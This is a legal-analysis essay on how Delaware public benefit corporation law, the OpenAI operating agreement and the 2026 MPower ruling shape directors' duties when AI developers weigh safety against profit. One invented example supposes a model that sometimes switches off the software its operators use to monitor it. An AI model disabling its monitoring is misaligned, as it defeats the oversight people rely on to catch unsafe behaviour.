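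OpenAI first used this contractual freedom in 2019, when its nonprofit set up a limited partnership, a similarly flexible form, to raise money from investors. In an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Not For Private Gain (2025) quotes the company's announcement that all investors and employees would sign agreements putting the OpenAI Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI later used OpenAI Global, LLC, which dates from December 2022, according to a court filing (OpenAI, 2025).

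The central sentence of OpenAI's operating agreement made the company's duties to the mission and to the OpenAI Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" (Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*). A notice also warned investors that they could lose everything, and that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody knew what role money would play after AGI (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*).

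The wording that gave the mission precedence over profit had more legal effect than the famous phrase about donations, which served only as a warning to investors. The phrase did not turn an investment into a gift. Investors could still receive profits up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit.

OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for a related holding company, shows how far such terms could go. Aestas might "never make a profit" and had no obligation to try. It could reinvest all of OpenAI Global's cash flow in research without owing its members anything, and members could not sell their interests without its consent. The same contractual freedom also allowed a term that had little to do with benefiting humanity, under which departing members forfeited their units unless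 they signed a general release of claims within 60 days.

On paper, the operating agreement bound OpenAI more tightly than a PBC's charter would by default. A PBC's directors would weigh the billions investors have at stake when deciding whether to delay an unsafe model, but the operating agreement gave that money no weight once the mission required a delay. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* gave this as a reason for leaving the structure, saying that the board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

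A PBC is also a corporation, so its charter can't remove directors' liability for disloyalty, whereas an LLC agreement can eliminate the duty of loyalty itself. Fried and Reiter conclude that the nonprofit's directors faced no fiduciary constraint on harming the LLC's investors. Their conclusion is probably right where the mission was at stake. It is less certain that investors would have had no claim against managers who enriched themselves, because the agreement was never publicly filed and its sentence about precedence does not plainly eliminate every duty.

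The agreement was much weaker in other respects. Most of the people who signed it stood to gain if the company ignored it, so enforcement depended mainly on the nonprofit and the officials who supervise charities. A contract also lasts only as long as the parties want it to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the Aestas agreement for its manager and, under a power of attorney, for the existing members, so the members' signatures provided little independent check. In 2025 OpenAI replaced the LLC with a PBC on terms it negotiated with the two attorneys general.

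The nonprofit's legal authority also did not guarantee control in practice. When its directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors had little legal basis for objecting, but he was back within days and all but one of the directors left.

### Promises that the company can rewrite

Even a charter isn't permanent. Lund and Pollman warn in *The Duality of Corporate Purpose* that shareholders and capital markets can reshape a company's social purpose despite legal protections. Promises that the board or its managers can rewrite on their own are even weaker.

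Some companies known for their missions never put them in their charters. The purpose clause of Hobby Lobby, an American chain of craft shops, has seventeen paragraphs and doesn't mention religion, according to Pollman. The company's commitment to biblical principles is in a separate statement that isn't binding. This hardly matters while five members of one family own the company and share its beliefs, but an AI developer that sells stock to the public can't count on its shareholders to share its mission.

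Mission statements are often too vague to enforce. Pollman cites research that found those of American public companies "rife with clichés". Safety frameworks tend to give more useful instructions but be less durable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, gives staff far more guidance on when to hold back a model than the words "benefits all of humanity" do, yet it is much easier to change.

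A company can strengthen a non-binding statement of principles by referring to it in a binding document. OpenAI's operating agreement gave precedence to the principles in the OpenAI Charter, but didn't specify which version. If the clause meant the current principles at any given time, anyone who could edit the Charter's web page could also change the company's obligations. A safer clause would specify a dated version and require the consent of someone outside management before any revision took effect.

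## What must directors of a public benefit corporation do?

A public benefit corporation (PBC) has a more secure legal basis than a mission-first clause in an ordinary charter, but it requires much less of directors than such a clause would. PBC directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. The law doesn't set how much weight each gets, so a board that has considered all three may favour profit or the mission.

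The rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs) are in *Public Benefit Corporations*, a subchapter of the Delaware Code with eight short sections, 361 to 368. Under section 361, the rest of Delaware company law still applies to PBCs except where the subchapter adds to it or differs, so their directors still owe the usual duties of care and loyalty. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are publicly traded or soon will be, in businesses from personal banking to AI.

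### Naming a benefit

Section 362 requires the charter to identify "one or more specific public benefits" in its purpose clause. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on some category of people, communities or interests. The company's own shareholders don't count as such a category, so paying them generous dividends doesn't qualify. The statute's open-ended list of examples includes artistic, medical, religious, scientific and technological effects.

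"The long-term benefit of humanity" is not very specific in the everyday sense, but the definition requires only an effect on at least one category of people, and the subchapter doesn't assign any official to judge the wording. Companies also have a practical reason to keep the wording general, since they can then change how they pursue the purpose without amending their charters. Practical Law (2020), a reference service for lawyers, gives the example of a PBC changing how it provides nutritious meals.

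A PBC must also identify itself as a PBC in the heading of its charter, on its stock certificates and in its notices of shareholder meetings, so an investor would struggle to argue later that the mission came as a surprise.

### Balancing without weights

Directors' central duty, under section 365(a), is to manage the company "in a manner that balances" the three interests. According to Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' articles, the official synopsis of the original bill called this a "tripartite balancing requirement".

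Directors must weigh a third interest alongside profit and the mission, though people often leave it out: the interests of "those materially affected by the corporation's conduct". The statute doesn't define this phrase. Practical Law's examples are employees, creditors, customers and suppliers, who all deal with the company directly, but the wording doesn't require direct dealings. On a plain reading, it also covers a translator whose work an AI model replaces, or a hospital whose network an attacker breaks into with the model's help. Their interests can conflict with the mission as well as with profit. For example, a developer might sincerely believe that its model will benefit humanity enormously and also know that it will put many translators out of work.

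Suppose a PBC has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The board can sell the model to everyone now, or offer it only to the makers of widely used software for six months, so they can fix their products before attackers get the same tool. The finance staff expect the restriction to cost $3 billion.

The directors read the forecast, hear from the security team and vote for the restriction. They reason that a wave of attacks would hurt millions of people who have never heard of the company, and they accept that shareholders may never recover the money. Directors of a public benefit corporation can lawfully decide on this basis, but directors of an ordinary company who admitted to the same reasoning would risk breaching their duty of loyalty.

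The same directors, with the same papers in front of them, could instead vote to sell the model to everyone. They might honestly believe that the mission favours release, because a rival will release something similar within weeks or because small hospitals need the tool as much as big software companies do. But they could also accept that the restriction would be somewhat better for the public, decide that $3 billion matters more, and still have balanced the three interests. Section 365(a) sets no order of priority and no minimum weight for the mission.

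The directors would breach the requirement if they considered only the revenue forecast, or if they refused to consider it because only humanity mattered. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) writes that PBC directors "can and must" balance, so they must weigh shareholders' interests too.

OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. An investor could argue that this clause is invalid because section 365(a) requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests, and a charter may not contradict Delaware law. But directors can probably meet that requirement by balancing these interests overall, even if they give one priority on one subject, especially when investors knew the terms. Delaware's attorney general also asked for the clause, though her approval wouldn't bind a judge.

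The phrase "in a manner that balances" could also help a board's critics, because it describes how directors run the company, not just how they cast a particular vote. If a board chose profit in every conflict for ten years, a shareholder might argue that it had considered the mission each time but never managed the company in a balanced manner. That is a reasonable reading of the text, but a judge would have to decide how often directors must put the mission ahead of profit, and the statute doesn't specify this.

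Luke Fletcher, a partner at the law firm Bates Wells, suggested in Pioneers Post's *Is OpenAI impact washing by becoming a public benefit corporation?* that this corporate form would require OpenAI's directors to make some attempt to mitigate AI's social and environmental harms. Even that may slightly overstate the duty, because directors could study a harm, conclude that the gains outweigh it and do nothing about it.

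### A report every two years

Section 366 requires a PBC, at least every two years, to send its shareholders a statement about how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it materially affects. The statement must give the board's objectives, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did.

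The board chooses the objectives and the standards. An AI developer could adopt the objective of releasing no model that gives serious help to people making weapons, and report each model's results in an outside laboratory's tests. It could instead decide that humanity benefits when more people use AI, and report the number of users. Either report would satisfy section 366 if its facts were accurate, but only the first would contain much information about safety.

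Delaware does not require a company to use an outside standard, obtain a certificate or publish the statement. According to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020), many other states are stricter and require outside evaluations, public annual reports or a director or officer responsible for the benefit. Andrew Kassoy co-founded B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies for their social performance and helped write benefit corporation laws. Pioneers Post reports his complaint that Delaware's rules for a PBC's social reporting are far less demanding than the rules most large companies must follow for their annual audited accounts.

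Section 366(c) lets a company's charter or bylaws go further and require more frequent statements, publication, or an outside standard or certificate. Even without such a clause, a listed PBC can hardly keep its statement private. Anyone who buys a share in Anthropic, for example, is entitled to receive its statement. But the statement is the company's assessment of itself, and section 366 sets no penalty for a bad result.

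### The acts of 2013 and 2020

The Delaware General Assembly created the state's public benefit corporation (PBC) with *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, which took effect on August 1, 2013. An existing company could become a PBC only if holders of 90% of each class of stock agreed, including stock that normally carried no vote, so an investor with just over 10% of one class could block the change. Shareholders who had not voted for the change could seek appraisal, in which a court sets a fair value for their shares. A PBC needed approval from holders of two-thirds of each class to give up its PBC status or change its named public benefit.

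The legislature later lowered the 90% threshold to two-thirds. In July 2020, the governor signed the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2020), which reduced the required vote to a majority for companies becoming or ceasing to be PBCs. The act also ended appraisal rights for shareholders of an ordinary company that becomes a PBC, gave directors more protection from liability and clarified which shareholders can sue over the balancing requirement.

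The 2020 amendments made the public benefit corporation form easier to adopt and to leave. A 2024 Pioneers Post article, written when OpenAI was planning its restructuring, warned that they could let the company take credit for a purpose while dodging accountability. But the legislature has not changed the wording of the balancing requirement or the reporting rules since 2013. The statute has never set weights for the interests directors must balance, and it has always let companies choose their own measures.

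### The rescue of MPower

For thirteen years, no Delaware court explained what PBC directors owe. The first direct case law came on July 29, 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed a suit over the financing of a student lender (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). The facts below come from his opinion in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026). He took the shareholders' allegations as true, as judges do before a trial.

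MPower Financing is a PBC that lends to international students who want to study in the United States. It has made more than $600 million in loans. In late 2024 it seemed to be heading towards profit, but its agreements with lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025. It had hired an investment bank to raise up to $100 million by selling shares at more than $20 each, but the effort failed.

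Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, owned about a quarter of MPower's common stock and held nearly $109 million of its debt. On January 20 they offered it $15 million. On January 30, one day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million on the condition that they could convert their debt into shares at $2.04 each. MPower's last financing round, in 2021, had valued its shares at $15.50. The conversion would give the two funds nearly 85% of the company and reduce everyone else's stake from 74.5% to about 15%.

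The board accepted these terms provisionally but remained free to look for better ones. Two directors whom Tilden Park had chosen did not vote. The board then gave the decision to a committee of three independent directors, who hired their own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian Capital. The committee told Gordian to look for the same amount of money with much less dilution. Gordian gave possible investors nine days to submit offers, did not approach several obvious candidates such as Sallie Mae, and turned away a group of existing shareholders who offered $20 million.

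MPower's lawyer and its chief executive both recommended a shareholder vote. In March, owners of more than half the stock wrote to the board to object to the deal and ask for a vote. The committee approved the deal on March 28 without one, at a slightly better price of $2.25 a share. The final agreement also let the two funds appoint seven directors between them and gave each fund a veto over mergers, new debt and the hiring or firing of managers.

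Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued, claiming that the committee had breached its fiduciary duties and that the funds had helped it do so. Both sides accepted that the deal transferred control of MPower. In an ordinary company, the transfer would have triggered the *Revlon* rule, which requires directors to get shareholders the best price reasonably available.

Delaware judges have often used the name *Revlon* for both a standard of conduct and a standard of review, but Cook separated them. He held that the standard of conduct, getting the best price, does not apply to PBC directors, because they must balance price against other interests. But he thought that enhanced scrutiny, the standard of review, might still apply, since a sale of control tempts directors in the same ways whatever the company's legal form. Under this version, which he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, a court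 might ask whether the directors' balancing fell "outside the range of reasonableness".

He didn't have to decide whether it applied, because the shareholders could not overcome section 365(b), which protects decisions that are informed, disinterested and not wildly irrational. The shareholders had conceded that they had no evidence of gross negligence and that the committee members were disinterested. MPower had received money it badly needed, so the deal wasn't a pure waste of its assets.

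The shareholders' remaining objection was that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal. Cook answered that this concerned only their own financial interests, "just one of the three interests" that the directors had to consider. In their written argument, the shareholders added that the committee had not balanced the interests at all, because no record showed that it had. Cook rejected this too, because it was missing from their original complaint and they offered no facts to support it. They had a legal right to inspect the company's books and records before suing, but they hadn't tried to use it. The claim against the funds failed along with the claim against the committee, and Cook dismissed the case permanently.

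Cook wrote that he would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim regardless of MPower's legal form, under two protections that ordinary companies can also have. One is an exculpation clause like the one in MPower's charter. The other is section 144 of the Delaware Code, which since 2025 has protected many deals that an independent committee approves in good faith.

### Choosing between buyers

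The ruling matters most to a PBC that is choosing between buyers. Suppose one bidder offers $100 billion for an AI developer and another offers $95 billion plus a credible plan to keep the safety staff and their testing rules. Strine wrote in a 2014 article that the PBC statute frees directors from the *Revlon* obligation to take the higher bid, and Cook quoted him at length. After the MPower ruling, the developer's board may accept either bid, and nothing in the ruling requires directors to prefer the more careful buyer.

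Cook left open how closely a judge would examine the choice. If enhanced scrutiny applies, giving up $5 billion for a detailed safety plan looks reasonable, but giving up $50 billion for a vague promise may not. Another 2014 article by Frederick Alexander and colleagues, which Cook also cited, suggested that courts might check whether directors had reasonably pursued the greatest total value for shareholders and the public together, and let the board decide how to divide it. Under that approach, directors might have to explain why they never asked the higher bidder to match the safety plan.

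Courts have also not settled what "informed" means in section 365(b) when control is changing hands. If directors lose the section's protection only through gross negligence, enhanced scrutiny of a PBC sale would rarely make a difference, but judges will have more to examine if directors must take reasonable steps to inform themselves. Cook described both views and did not choose between them, since the shareholders would have lost under either.

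Cook also didn't say how many of the three interests directors must neglect before they count as uninformed. The shareholders failed because they complained about only one. Read literally, the same reasoning could protect a board that studied the price carefully but ignored the mission, since its critics could show neglect of only two. Cook probably didn't intend that, because he described balancing all three interests as a legal requirement. But the case didn't require him to rule on such a board.

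Cook's ruling also doesn't explain how directors should balance competing interests. Latsonas wrote four weeks later that Delaware courts had not defined what the balance requires, and that PBCs would keep favouring shareholders "in the absence of case-law". There is now case law, but it still doesn't define what the balance requires. Cook is a trial judge, so the Delaware Supreme Court could disagree with any part of the ruling.

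### Does a record make the duty real?

Lawyers who advise PBC boards have treated the ruling as a reason to document directors' work. In *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, Greco and Guarnera (2026), of the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, recommend that directors inform themselves about each of the three interests throughout a sale, and that the minutes and board papers show that they did.

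This advice supports the view that the duty has real effects. Before the board in the earlier example can sell its security model to everyone, somebody has to write a paper on what attackers might do with it, and the directors have to discuss that paper. A director who cares only about revenue must listen to the objections and answer them in front of colleagues. The statement to shareholders that section 366 requires every two years adds to the record. Shareholders can ask to inspect that record, and if the minutes on a major release never mention the public, the shareholders have the sort of evidence that MPower's shareholders lacked. Cook accepted that a plaintiff might be able to plead bad faith by alleging that directors "utterly failed to attempt" to balance, although the statute limits that argument when the directors have no conflict of interest.

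Critics reply that all of this is procedure. Greg Curtis runs Holdfast Collective, the nonprofit that owns shares in the clothing company Patagonia, a well-known PBC. He told Latsonas that the form can become "greenwashing completely", because boards have wide discretion over both how they run the company and how they report on its purpose to shareholders. He thinks competing aims let managers justify almost anything while avoiding real scrutiny.

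The statute's text and the MPower ruling mostly support the critics. Section 365(a) doesn't require directors to document their balancing, though Greco and Guarnera's advice is a sensible precaution. MPower's committee won without having to produce any record of balancing or show that the deal was good for students. The rescue may well have been good for them, since it kept the lender in business, but the opinion contains no evidence either way.

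The duty to consider the public can still sway undecided directors, and it gives directors who care about the mission a reason to put it on the agenda. It does little to restrain a board that has already made up its mind. Directors who read a frightening safety report, discuss it for two hours and release the model anyway have complied with section 365(a), and the minutes of that discussion would be their best defence.

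## How does a purpose clause protect directors when investors sue?

When investors sue a PBC's directors for putting the mission ahead of profit, the directors should nearly always win if they studied the decision first and had no conflict of interest. But in most of these cases, the directors of an ordinary company would have won too. The purpose clause changes the outcome mainly when directors admit they expect shareholders to lose money permanently.

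### Layers of protection

The outermost layer of protection is section 365(b) of the Delaware Code, which covers decisions that involve the balancing requirement. A director satisfies her fiduciary duties if such a decision is "both informed and disinterested" and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Greco and Guarnera call this a statutory business judgment rule. It closely resembles the ordinary rule, but the legislature wrote it for directors balancing three interests, so it also covers a decision to give up shareholder returns to benefit the public.

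The statute doesn't define "informed". In the MPower case, Cook gave the word its ordinary meaning. He noted that section 144, by contrast, specifies the facts directors must know before they approve a deal in which a colleague has a personal interest. On the most lenient reading, directors count as uninformed only if they were grossly negligent, which in Delaware company law is close to recklessness.

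A director is disinterested if she has no personal stake in the choice. Many directors of AI developers own stock in the company. Under section 365(c), owning stock does not by itself create a conflict, unless it would also create one in an ordinary company. An investor therefore can't attack a director's vote to delay or release a model solely because she owns $50 million of stock.

The last part of the test, about sound judgment, amounts to a ban on waste, which is extremely hard to prove. The investor must show that the company got "nothing whatsoever for what it gave", a phrase Cook quoted from an earlier case. A company that delays a model gets time to test it further and repair it. The investor must also plead facts suggesting that the directors failed some part of the test, and the directors don't have to prove at the outset that they passed.

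If section 365(b) does not protect a decision, the directors may have breached the balancing requirement. Section 365(c) then limits what they may have to pay. Unless they have a conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation or indemnification (the company covering a director's legal costs).

In effect, a failure to balance counts as carelessness, and an exculpation clause protects directors from paying damages for carelessness. The statute doesn't supply this clause, so the company needs to include one in its charter.

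Founders can also give up this protection, because section 365(c) applies "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". An AI developer that wanted its directors to face more risk for failing the balancing requirement could write into its charter that ignoring the mission counts as bad faith. Investors would probably ask that ignoring shareholders' financial interests count as bad faith too.

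### A $4 billion delay

In this invented case, a listed Delaware company has trained a model that sometimes switches off the software its operators use to monitor it. The safety team wants three months to fix the fault. The finance chief expects the delay to cost $4 billion, mostly in customers lost to a rival that will launch first. That is a large sum even for a leading developer. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

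The company has seven directors, and none has a stake in the rival. They spend a day on the test results and the sales forecast, then vote six to one to wait. The rival launches, the company's share price drops, and a hedge fund that owns 3% of the stock prepares to sue.

The fund's lawyers first ask for the board's minutes. MPower's shareholders skipped this step, and the law firm Cooley, in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), expects sophisticated shareholders to start with such a request from now on. The minutes the fund requested record that an accident could bring lawsuits and drive away business customers, and that a delay would therefore protect the company's long-term value.

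Suppose the company is an ordinary corporation. The fund files a derivative complaint because the company suffered the loss. The complaint alleges that the directors were careless because they overreacted to a few odd test results, and disloyal because they cared more about the public than shareholders. It asks for $4 billion in damages and an order to release the model.

The directors move to dismiss. Under Delaware's court rules, a shareholder with a derivative claim must either ask the board to bring the case itself or plead specific facts showing that at least half the directors could not consider that request impartially. Directors are generally considered able to do so if they face no serious risk of personal liability. Here the exculpation clause rules out damages for carelessness, and the fund has no evidence of disloyalty, so the judge would very probably dismiss the case on this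 ground. If not, the business judgment rule would defeat it.

The fund would have a much better case if one sentence in the minutes instead said that the directors expected shareholders never to recover the $4 billion, and accepted this because the danger to the public mattered more. Even if the directors had looked at the same papers and cast the same votes, the fund could allege that six directors deliberately pursued something other than the company's value for its shareholders, which may be bad faith. The exculpation clause doesn't cover bad faith, so those six would face personal liability, and the fund would no longer have to leave the decision about suing to them. A judge could well allow the case to go to trial.

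The fund would still struggle to get a useful remedy. MPower's shareholders sued on August 6, 2025, and two weeks later Cook refused to speed up the case. He heard argument on the motion to dismiss in April 2026 and ruled on July 29, almost a year after the shareholders sued. On that timetable, a three-month delay would end long before a judge could order the release.

The remaining remedy is damages, which would go to the company. Even if the fund won the full $4 billion, its 3% share would be worth at most $120 million, and six individuals could not pay anywhere near $4 billion. But the prospect of a trial that puts their own money at risk could make directors vote differently next time, or at least change what they record in the minutes.

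### The same delay in a PBC

If the company is a PBC, the fund has to show that the directors failed to balance the three interests. A fund with 3% meets the minimum shareholding that Section 367 requires for such a suit, but it will find it harder to work out what to allege in the complaint.

*Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the complaint in the MPower case used the words "public benefit" only once, to describe the company's legal form. Cook held that shareholders who claim directors were uninformed must address all three interests. A complaint about the lost $4 billion addresses only the shareholders' financial interest. The hedge fund would also have to allege that the board neglected the public and the people the model might harm, which would be implausible because the directors gave up the $4 billion for the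 sake of both groups.

In practice, this makes Cook's pleading rule very hard to satisfy for an investor who thinks the board was too generous to the mission. An investor who thinks the board ignored the mission can at least make allegations about two of the three interests. Another judge might let an investor proceed by showing that directors completely ignored shareholders' financial interests, since the statute requires directors to weigh them.

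The frank sentence in the minutes now helps the directors, because it shows they knew the cost and weighed it against the danger. They were informed and disinterested, and a sensible person could approve of the delay, so they have satisfied their fiduciary duties under section 365(b). The judge should therefore dismiss the case without considering the exculpation clause.

Suppose instead that the minutes show the directors refused to read the sales forecast because they considered money irrelevant. In an ordinary company, the fund could allege gross negligence and bad faith. In a PBC, the directors have probably failed to balance competing interests, and section 365(b) may not protect them because they chose not to inform themselves about shareholders' interests. But without a conflict of interest, they would still owe no damages, because of section 365(c) and the exculpation clause. A judge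 could in principle declare that they had breached their duty or order them to reconsider, but by then the company would have released the model.

| What the minutes show | Ordinary company | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Directors studied the cost and thought the delay would protect long-term value | The directors win under the business judgment rule | The directors win under section 365(b) |
| Directors studied the cost and expected shareholders never to recover it | The case may go to trial, and directors may owe damages | The directors win under section 365(b) |
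| Directors refused to consider the cost | The case may go to trial, and directors may owe damages | The directors may have breached their duty but owe no damages |

The PBC result in the last row assumes that the company has an exculpation clause and has not opted out of section 365(c).

### How much the clause adds

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, gave a similar example at Stanford in February 2024, when an audience member asked what the company owed its investors. According to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI* (2024), she said that being a PBC left Anthropic "somewhat legally protected from shareholder lawsuits" if, say, it held back "Claude 7" because it wasn't sure the model was safe enough. She said the protection was not perfect, but that a traditional company would face "a much bigger risk" of trouble with shareholders who disliked the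 decision.

Directors of a company without a purpose clause generally face a somewhat bigger risk when investors sue, and a much bigger one only in the lower rows of the table. An ordinary board that delays a model for safety can nearly always give an honest commercial reason. Anthropic's founders would find this easier than most. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company on its structure, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the founders believe safety and commercial success go hand in hand. Directors of an ordinary company who sincerely held that belief could record it in their minutes and rely on the business judgment rule.

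The purpose clause becomes valuable if caution turns out to be bad for business. Delaying a model's release might protect people who will never be customers from harms that nobody could trace back to the company, while a less careful rival permanently takes the market. Directors of an ordinary company who recognized this would have to release the model unless they could find a commercial argument for delay that they believed. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could delay the release and say openly that they were doing it to protect those people.

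The clause also makes it safer for directors to record their real reasons. An ordinary board has reason to leave concern for humanity out of its records, but evidence that a PBC's directors weighed the public's interests helps them under section 365(b). The safety team can then argue that a danger matters in itself, without having to present every concern as lost revenue, and this may affect decisions more often than lawsuits do.

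Section 365(b) can also protect people outside the boardroom. Suppose an independent laboratory had pressed the company's directors to delay, and the fund sued it for helping them breach their duties. An exculpation clause protects directors from damages but doesn't protect those who assist them. Cook pointed out that under section 365(b), if the directors have satisfied their duties, there is no breach for anyone else to have assisted, so the claim against the laboratory fails as well. For the same reason, a judge has no grounds for ordering the directors to change course.

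However, PBC status also creates a kind of claim that an ordinary company doesn't face. The law firm Farrell Fritz warns in *From Algorithms to Altruism* that shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance competing interests, and that such suits could be costly and distracting. A PBC's board could therefore face complaints from both sides over the same model. But the protections in sections 365(b) and (c) apply whichever interest the directors favoured, so a shareholder who wanted a longer delay would face most of the same difficulties as the hedge fund.

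Morrison Foerster caution that PBC status is no "get out of jail free" card, and advise directors to consider all three interests actively. That is sensible advice, because a board can't know how the next judge will read the statute. But the warning somewhat overstates the damages that disinterested directors risk.

Lawsuits may not be a safety-minded board's main worry. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Harvard Law Review's series on developments in the law, asks whether AI companies that weaken their shareholders have been "solving for the wrong variable". It suggests that in private AI companies, other groups in the technology industry may pose a greater threat to the mission. In November 2023, for example, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned, and no clause about fiduciary duties could have made them stay. The argument is weaker once a company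 sells shares to the public, because far more investors can then sue.

### Did the investors agree?

Directors can also make an argument that doesn't depend on the details of section 365. Investors accepted the company's public purpose, either by voting to put the clause in the charter or by buying shares later knowing it was there, so they have little reason to complain when directors pursue it.

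The share price strengthens the argument. A buyer who expects the mission to cost money can offer less for the shares or buy something else. If the board then spends $4 billion on a delay, the buyer has in theory already received a discount for that possibility. By suing, she would be seeking the profits of an ordinary company on shares she bought at the lower price of a PBC.

The Craigslist case offers some support for this. Chandler relied partly on the "Inc." after the company's name in holding that its directors had to promote value for stockholders. By the same reasoning, an investor who buys stock in a company whose name ends in "PBC" has fair warning that its directors will not serve stockholders alone.

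Anthropic gave that warning prominently. Its legal name is Anthropic, PBC. The cover of its prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026, describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure," explains the balancing requirement and quotes the purpose. It also directs readers to the risk factors about governance. Anthropic was a PBC from the start, so no investor bought into an ordinary company that later converted.

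Under section 362(c) of the Delaware Code, a public benefit corporation whose name doesn't reveal its status must disclose that status to each person who buys new stock from it. The company doesn't have to do this if it sells the stock in an offering registered under federal securities law, presumably because buyers can read about its status in the registration statement.

All this makes a judge less likely to sympathise with an investor who claims surprise. It is less clear that it gives directors a separate legal defence. Cook dismissed the MPower case under the statute's provisions on directors' duties and did not rely on any agreement by the shareholders.

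### A clause is not a decision

An investor can accept that directors should balance profit against safety and still object to how they did it. For example, someone who buys Anthropic stock with notice of the purpose clause has not, by doing so, approved a particular three-month delay that costs $4 billion.

Delaware's Supreme Court applied this distinction in *In re Investors Bancorp* (2017). Shareholders had approved a general plan for paying directors in stock, and the directors then used it to grant themselves large awards. The court held that the shareholder vote did not ratify the awards, because the plan had left the directors to decide on them. A purpose clause leaves directors far more discretion than a pay plan does.

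The directors' best reply is that they need only show that investors accepted a company in which directors make such choices, not that investors approved the delay itself. The Investors Bancorp directors were paying themselves, so they could not use the business judgment rule and had to rely on the shareholders' vote. Directors who gain nothing from delaying a model can rely on section 365(b) instead. This answers the objection, but it also means the investors' approval adds little to their defense, since informed and disinterested directors win without it and it won't protect directors who are enriching themselves.

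How clearly the company explained its purpose to investors also matters. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks that Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. An investor might fairly say that she knew the board had to balance the purpose against profit but had no reason to expect it to give up $4 billion. An index fund may buy the stock automatically, without anyone at the fund or any of its savers reading about the purpose.

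But neither complaint changes the directors' duties. The charter's purpose clause binds shareholders who never read it, just as its voting rules do, and section 365(b) has no exception for investors who expected the mission to cost them little. If a company misdescribes its plans, investors may have a claim under securities law, but that claim is separate from the directors' duty to balance.

### Lawful but unfair

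Delaware judges can block directors' actions even when the statute and the charter permit them. The leading case is *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1971). Dissident shareholders planned to contest the election of Chris-Craft's board. The directors used a new power in Delaware law to bring the annual meeting forward from January 11 to December 8, and moved it to Cortland, a small city in upstate New York. The earlier date gave the dissidents about five fewer weeks to win support.

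The directors had followed the rules on changing the date, but Delaware's Supreme Court restored the original one because the directors had used their power to keep themselves in office. "Inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible", the court wrote. A hedge fund might use this principle to argue against a PBC's board that a delay can be lawful under section 365 and still treat investors unfairly.

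The argument is weak when the delay is honest. The court in *Schnell* objected to directors who were manipulating an election for their own benefit, and it did not claim a general power to reverse decisions that cost shareholders money. Section 365(b) also goes further than the statute on meeting dates, which only gave directors a legal power. Under Section 365(b), directors who meet its conditions have satisfied their fiduciary duties, which leaves a judge much less room to find their conduct inequitable. No Delaware court has yet said whether a judge could still do so.

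*Schnell* would matter more if directors used the mission to protect their jobs, because investors who accepted the purpose clause did not agree to lose their votes. Suppose shareholders of a PBC are about to vote the board out over a series of expensive delays, and the directors postpone the meeting, arguing that their replacements would be reckless with AI. Even if they believed this, they would be interfering with a vote on their own seats. They could hardly claim to be disinterested under section 365(b), and a judge could restore the original meeting date, as the court did in 1971.

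### Promising not to sue

Investors can sometimes waive fiduciary claims before the events that lead to them, but Delaware limits such waivers. The main authority is *New Enterprise Associates v. Rich*, a dispute over Fugue, a cloud-security startup. The facts here are the investors' allegations, as Laster (2023) sets them out in *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P., et al. v. Rich, et al*, the first of his two opinions in the case.

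New Enterprise Associates, a venture capital firm, had put $36.1 million into Fugue. In early 2021 Fugue failed to find a buyer and was running out of money. An investor named George Rich led a rescue that raised about $8 million at $0.61 a share, and New Enterprise Associates' economic stake fell from 32% to 14%. As part of the deal, the firm and other shareholders agreed in writing not to sue the directors over a future sale of the company if the board and most of the new preferred shareholders approved the sale.

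Two months after the rescue, Snyk expressed interest in buying Fugue. The board, by then made up of Rich, another new investor and the chief executive, sold more shares at the rescue price to a selected group that included the two investors. The directors also granted themselves millions of cheap options. When the sale to Snyk went through, the preferred shareholders made nearly 750% and the option holders 3,200%, at the expense of everyone else.

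New Enterprise Associates sued despite its promise, and Laster let the case proceed. In his second opinion, in May 2023, he concluded that directors' duties are not "immutable" and that parties can tailor them even without a statute that says so, according to Millard (2023), in *Court of Chancery Denies Motion to Dismiss*. He also rejected the argument that the duty of loyalty is too important to waive in advance, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *New Enterprise Associates stockholders advance waiver of fiduciary duty claims is enforceable*. But public policy does not let a contract shield people who cause harm intentionally, and the investors had alleged facts that suggested bad faith.

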